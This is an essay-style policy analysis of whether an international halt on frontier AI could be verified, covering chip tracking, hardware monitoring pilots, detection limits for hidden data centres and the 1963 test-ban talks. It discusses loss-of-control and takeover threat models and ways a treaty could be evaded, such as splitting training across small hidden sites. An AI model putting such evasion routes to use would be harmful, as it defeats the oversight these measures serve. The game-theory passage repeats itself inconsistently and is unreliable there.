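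One reply is that people would lose less from a halt than Koonin's list suggests. Existing models and specialised medical systems would stay legal, so an oncologist would keep today's tools. She would lose whatever better general models might have offered, which could be a great deal, but most voters don't campaign for products that don't exist yet. AI companies and their investors do, so the lobby against a halt may be narrower than Koonin expects, though still very rich.

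The climate comparison also misses that a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control suffers the harm itself, whereas a country that breaks a climate agreement gets the whole benefit of cheap energy and suffers only a small part of the harm from its own emissions. Koonin counts the strategic gains from leading in AI, but when he discusses national interest he leaves out the chance of losing control of it.

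How much this matters depends on the size of that chance. Suppose a government scores winning the race safely as 10 and a catastrophe as −90, and counts everything else as 0. If its rival has stopped, and it puts the risk of racing at q, racing is worth

10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q.

Suppose a government scores winning the race safely at 10, a catastrophe at −90 and a halt by both sides at 0. If its rival would also stop, it should race when it puts the risk of catastrophe from racing below 10% and stop when it puts the risk above 10%. At a risk of 20%, racing is worth −10, so the government would prefer a joint halt. But if it thinks its rival would go on alone and cause a catastrophe 15% of the time, stopping is worth −13.5, and it will race even though it believes in the danger. These scores are invented, and they ignore the cost of living under a victorious rival, which would make racing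 more attractive.

The objection is right that belief may not be enough, but that doesn't mean governments will race whatever they believe. A government that took Hinton's figure seriously could have good reason to halt if its rival did too. Trump calls AI almost completely good, which suggests that he puts the risk far below 10%. His refusal to slow down therefore doesn't show what a president who feared extinction would do, and no leader of a major power has yet made that decision while holding that fear.

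Researchers who study arms control also disagree about what the national interest requires. Koonin notes that his colleague Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, considers the race between the superpowers dangerous enough to justify a rapid move to détente with China, based on AI arms control. Koonin broadly agrees with him about how serious the danger is, but his case against a treaty depends heavily on his view that inspectors of AI would have nothing to find. If inspectors could show each government that the other had stopped, the rival's 15% risk in the example would disappear, and a government that believed in the danger would have much less reason to race.

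## Why do some groups put verification first?

Some groups share Koonin's view that a treaty is worth little if inspectors can't check it, but think engineers can solve the problem. The tools may take years to build, so they want the work to start before any government asks for it. If they are right, verification research also creates political will, so a group that worries mainly about a lack of political will might still fund it.

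### Why governments might not negotiate without it

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in detail that two governments can both prefer a deal and still fail to reach one, as in the stag hunt, if neither can catch the other cheating. They wrote the report for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the 27 authors include Aaron Scher of MIRI and Corin Katzke, who co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*.

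The history of arms control gives some support to groups that put verification first. Governments spent decades discussing a ban on chemical weapons and didn't agree to one until they had worked out how to verify it. They accepted a ban on biological weapons without a verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret breaches were unlikely to threaten them seriously. So a government seems to demand more checking when it has more to lose if others cheat.

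A government that hears from campaigners how powerful superintelligence would be may become keener on a halt, but it will also want much stronger proof that its rivals have stopped.

Inspectors also have to find cheating quickly. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each month of a joint halt is worth 4 points to a state, each month of racing alone is worth 5, and each month of a joint race is worth 2. Over two years, a state that keeps the agreement earns 96 points. A state that cheats for n months before its rival finds out, and then races against that rival, earns

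5n + 2(24 − n) = 48 + 3n.

Cheating therefore benefits the cheater only if it stays hidden for more than 16 months. The numbers are invented, and they don't account for the chance that the cheater finishes a decisive system in month six, which would make discovery in month seven too late.

### The Oxford findings

Harack and colleagues deliberately make hard assumptions about verification. They assume that developers can split training across many data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms may quickly reduce the computing needed for a given ability. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even that work in detail. A verification method that works under all these assumptions should still work if some of them turn out to be false.

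They then judge whether states could verify different kinds of agreement.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
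| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A halt would depend mostly on regulating computing in data centres, so by this account nobody could verify one today. Yet Scher and colleagues at MIRI say their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. The two claims are compatible because they assume different amounts of political will. MIRI's draft would let inspectors into data centres and have owners switch off chips that inspectors can't check. Harack and colleagues are looking for checks that a military would accept, which must reveal almost nothing beyond compliance. The missing technology would mostly replace access that governments won't give.

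The proposed replacement resembles the system that MIRI's researchers later designed. Each data centre would produce short codes that identify the data its computers handled without revealing it. Its owner would later send the original data to a neutral data centre, built and guarded jointly by both states, where programs would check that the data matched the codes and that the work obeyed the rules. The codes could come from security features already present in some leading AI chips or from new devices on the network cables. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install the new devices in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the world's stock of chips.

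Some groups that put verification first expect that, with a serious effort, governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years. But they also say AI computing will stay largely unverifiable without the political will to build and install the equipment. Verification would then depend on the same political will it is supposed to create.

Governments could escape this circle by starting with cheap steps. Harack and colleagues suggest that states track chips and the machines that make them, and keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment so that later inspections would reveal fewer military secrets. Neither step requires a rival's consent, and private groups can do much of the early research without any government. This supports starting verification research early more than it supports putting verification ahead of persuasion, because someone will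 eventually have to persuade governments to pay for the rest.

### Building pilot systems

Amodo and Lucid Computing are two of the companies doing the early research. In Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, they give examples of what a developer might need to prove:

- Its chips are only running finished models and not training new ones.
- The model it is running is the one that passed agreed safety tests.
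- It is training a new model with the code and data it declared.

Amodo is building a pilot system that taps the network connections of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and repeats some of the chips' work to check it. It is also working on ways to measure power use and to prove that an owner has wiped a chip's memory. Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes, so its results should be better evidence than a company's tests of its own product.

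These trials are small, since a rack is one cabinet of computers and MIRI's researchers want methods that work at sites with 100,000 chips or more. The companies also say they need governments and AI developers to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim. Engineers who work long before politicians settle on rules may build a good check for a rule that nobody adopts. Amodo's answer is to develop several designs at once, so that politicians have a choice.

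Amodo received its largest known grant from people worried about dangerous AI. In a 2024 grant round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated $4.1 million to hardware that can prove how people are using AI chips (*SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, 2024). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied $2.7 million of it, and the organisers recommended $1.2 million for Amodo. The whole round was about half what MIRI plans to spend in 2026.

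The 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* argues for such hardware on the grounds that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that nobody has a credible way around them.

Other funders have offered money for similar work. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* set aside between $2 million and $10 million. Longview wants hardware that could verify a treaty between the United States and China, and also chips that can prove their location, which would help Washington enforce its export controls. The second use may make Beijing suspicious of the hardware.

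### The staff who asked for tools

On 28 July 2026, soon after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control, and that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and another 90 had signed a day later.

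The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a stop or a pause. This probably helped it attract many senior people, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it. By one count, about 10% of Anthropic's employees signed, about 3% of OpenAI's and about 2% of Google DeepMind's.

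*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the*, Zvi's commentary on the letter, collects the signatories' reasons, which differ a lot. Leo Gao of OpenAI believes that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down if people are to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll thinks the world may urgently want a slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposes a stop and hopes for many superintelligences.

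Starting with tools has the advantage that people who disagree about whether to halt AI development can still agree to build the means of halting it. A petition for a ban would have lost the support of Ball and probably of Amodei, who later described a pause as undesirable. However, a coalition that agrees only on tools may split when someone proposes to use them. Company leaders also have an interest in saying that the tools don't exist yet, because it gives them a reason to continue development.

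Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for playing down the danger. The signatories had written that a better future through AI "is not guaranteed", but Soares said experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He said officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety in that way. Zvi shares some of his concern but thinks fewer people would have signed a more explicit letter. Both have a point, because the mild wording suits a request for research money but gives readers little reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt.

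### How small can a hidden site be?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which started in Amsterdam in May 2021, works on both persuasion and verification. Its founders thought most researchers neglected the general public. Its director, Otto Barten, once estimated from the group's own surveys that about 15% of Americans were aware of extinction risk from AI. He called low awareness a major reason ambitious regulation fails, because people won't solve a problem they don't know about.

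Barten's group began with persuasion and later added treaty design. *New AI safety treaty paper out* lists customs records, remote monitoring of data centres and inspections among the ways to enforce a treaty under which governments would pause development when necessary. In its latest work, the group asks whether such checks would still work as dangerous models become cheaper to train.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks. Governments must stop the owners of monitored chips from breaking the rules, track every new chip from the factory, and find chips that are already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. As a last resort, officials can switch off a monitored data centre or halt the few factories that make AI chips, but they can't do anything about a site they haven't found.

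By one estimate, searchers can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. A site of 10,000 uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look strange on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. In one test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

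In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a short summary of their paper, Barten and Koopmanschap (2026) conclude that governments can probably enforce a pause as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. If a government deliberately hides its sites, this estimate doesn't hold, and they can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to hide.

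Sales records put only a loose limit on how many AI chips could be hidden. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think more work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were as powerful as H100s, they would be enough for a hundred secret sites of 10,000 chips each.

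Whether a site of that size is dangerous depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Running at full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, in about 28 hours. Koopmanschap and Barten note that other proposals, including one by Miotti, would ban only training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. The same site, hidden just below the detection limit, would need more than three years to reach that, so it might be discovered before it finished.

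Dangerous training runs may also become harder to detect as the computing they require falls. Suppose such a run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If the requirement falls threefold each year, the run would need only 10,000 in about two years. If it falls 60-fold each year, which MIRI's researchers have suggested is possible, that would take about seven months. Developers might also split the run across ten sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents each, none of which would look unusual from above. Harack and colleagues assume that such splitting works well, and if they are right, detection from above would fail sooner.

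Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the estimate relies on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They don't study how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement, or what they would do after finding a breach. They say that cheaper monitoring would raise political will by allowing permitted work to continue, which is plausible, but they offer no evidence for it.

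Their work strengthens Barnett's case for tracking new chips immediately, because each year of delay adds to the untracked chips that governments might later have to find.

### Does the Future of Life Institute fund both?

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has funded both persuasion and verification. It contributed $1 million to the 2024 hardware round, nearly all of which went to university projects and none to Amodo. In February 2026 it launched a national campaign for AI regulation that could cost up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). The campaign began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

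Its other grants show a similar pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page highlights projects in journalism, film, religion and family policy, along with some research, but describes none of them as verification. The institute's *2024 Grants* page includes general support for Encode, which organises young people to influence policymakers. Allwork.Space's *More than 1100 tech workers urge U.S. to back global effort* (2026) lists Encode AI among the non-profits that supported the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

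The institute therefore appears to spend much more on persuasion than on verification, but the $8 million and the $1 million come from different years and neither is a full budget. It also makes many grants through separate competitions, which may have included verification work. It does treat persuasion and verification as things to fund together.

### Which of these groups are alignment pessimists?

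Most of the groups that emphasise verification aren't alignment pessimists, or would have reason to emphasise it even if they weren't. Harack and colleagues avoid the word "superintelligence" and list trade and the prevention of war among the reasons for AI agreements. Amodo and Lucid Computing write about pacing AI. The letter's signatories range from people who fear extinction to people who look forward to superintelligence, and most work for companies trying to build more powerful AI.

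The Existential Risk Observatory takes extinction seriously, but its treaty would pause development under certain conditions, which someone who thinks researchers have a fair chance of solving alignment could support. The Future of Life Institute is closer to the pessimists. It publicised a call to prohibit superintelligence in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and it promotes a study by Anthony Aguirre, who argues that superintelligent agents would take power from the people who built them. But many people who want a prohibition may think that alignment is merely unsolved, and the institute welcomes them too.

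Different estimates of the risk help to explain the groups' priorities. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% may oppose a halt today but still want governments to be able to halt AI if the evidence gets worse. A pessimist thinks the evidence is already bad enough to justify a halt. So a person can put verification first because they doubt that a halt is necessary, even if they don't think verification is scarcer than political will.

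### The test-ban talks of 1963

The negotiations over nuclear tests are a useful check on the argument because the governments agreed to ban some tests and not others. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963, and Washington asked for seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some suspicious sites. Inspections would also have given each side an opportunity to spy. The treaty the governments signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

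Washington could have got more assurance from the three inspections Khrushchev offered, with better seismographs, than from the seven it demanded with the existing ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that seismographs record 100 unexplained tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. Three inspections have a 3% chance of finding the test and seven have a 7% chance. If better seismographs cut the unexplained tremors to 20, including the test, three inspections have a 15% chance, about twice what seven had before. Real inspectors would do better by visiting the most suspicious sites, but they too would benefit from having fewer tremors to check.

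Daley thinks the numbers three and seven were political, reflecting how much doubt each government was willing to accept rather than an expert's reading of the seismic evidence. He also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. A country could muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Opponents of a ban assumed this would be easy and said that any chance of it made a treaty worthless. Supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a country that was caught. The technical facts limited what either side could reasonably claim, but didn't settle how much risk to accept.

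The 1963 treaty alone can't show whether detection technology or political will explains which nuclear tests governments banned. They banned the tests they could detect from a distance and kept the ones they couldn't, which seems to support the view that technology mattered. But tests in the atmosphere also spread radioactive fallout, which frightened voters, and underground tests mostly didn't. Governments may therefore have had more political will to ban the tests that were easiest to verify.

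Later events suggest that verification helps but isn't enough. A group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The United States signed it, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and the treaty has never come into force. The United States and the Soviet Union did ratify a smaller agreement, a limit on the size of underground tests that they had signed in 1974. They ratified it only in 1990, two years after the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side's scientists measured the other's explosions. The Cold War was also ending by then, so the experiment can't fully explain the ratification. Amodo cites the experiment as a model for AI.

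The failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963 was probably more political than technical. Poor seismology created doubt about detecting underground tests, but the two sides were only four inspections apart, and leaders determined to ban all tests could probably have compromised on the number and settled their other differences. The danger for AI is that governments might again ban only what is easy to see. The United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground for more than 25 years after 1963. A treaty that covered large declared training runs but ignored small sites could likewise let developers continue.

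Daley also argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. Chip records that prove a country obeyed the rules may also show its rival how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, or when its leading company runs experiments. A government that fears this will share less. Its rival will then be less sure of its compliance, and politicians who oppose the agreement will use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks. Better AI makes the problem worse because it can extract more secrets from the same records. Harack and colleagues would reply that hashes reveal almost nothing, but Daley doubts that anyone has shown this for a whole system facing a hostile state.

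Daley adds that "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists." A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has little reason to let its rival monitor it. Even so, he wants the two countries to test monitoring tools together before negotiators commit to positions, and to do so much faster than the nuclear experts did. He supports early work on verification but does not expect it to produce a treaty.

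### Can anyone verify a pause in AI?

Some critics think engineering won't help, because nobody can verify how capable a country's AI is. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir argues that inspectors can visit a nuclear centrifuge plant but can't inspect a model in the same way. AI depends on data, algorithms, computing and talent spread across the world economy. A pause would therefore require each country to give up an advantage on trust, and Washington and Beijing don't trust each other.

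Amir gives two recent examples. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei's phones within a year of the United States restricting chip exports to China. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend its most capable models, and Anthropic said the weakness that worried officials could already be reproduced in rival systems. Amir concludes that governments should give up on a pause and adopt rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as human control over lethal weapons and emergency communication between governments.

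Supporters of a halt reply that inspectors don't need to measure a model's abilities if they can control the computing used to train it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that only a few firms, mainly TSMC of Taiwan, can make AI chips, and that they all depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Copying this supply chain would probably take more than a decade. The chips are also so specialised that tracking them would hardly affect other industries.

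Amir's examples are weaker than they look. China had no reason to obey American export controls, which were meant to hold it back, so SMIC's success is weak evidence of whether China would keep an agreement it had signed. SMIC is also a large, known company, and inspectors could visit its factories. The Anthropic case shows that a government can shut down a leading company's models, which stayed offline for several weeks, according to Fortune. A government can't do the same to a rival country's companies, which is why supporters of a halt want an agreement.

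The reply about computing has weaknesses too. Daley notes that a finished model can gain new abilities without more training if its owner gives it more computing while it works. Crossing a limit on training is therefore a warning sign of dangerous AI but doesn't measure it. Better algorithms and hidden chips weaken the limit further. So Amir is right that governments can't verify capability directly. They can probably verify large-scale computing, but that would be enough for a halt only while dangerous AI needs a lot of it.

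He prefers rules that benefit a country whatever its rivals do, and which rules do so also depends on what governments believe. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, states pause without having to trust each other if they expect an uncontrolled superintelligence to be extremely bad, so for them a pause would also be such a rule. Verification matters to governments that are less afraid but would still rather halt together than race.
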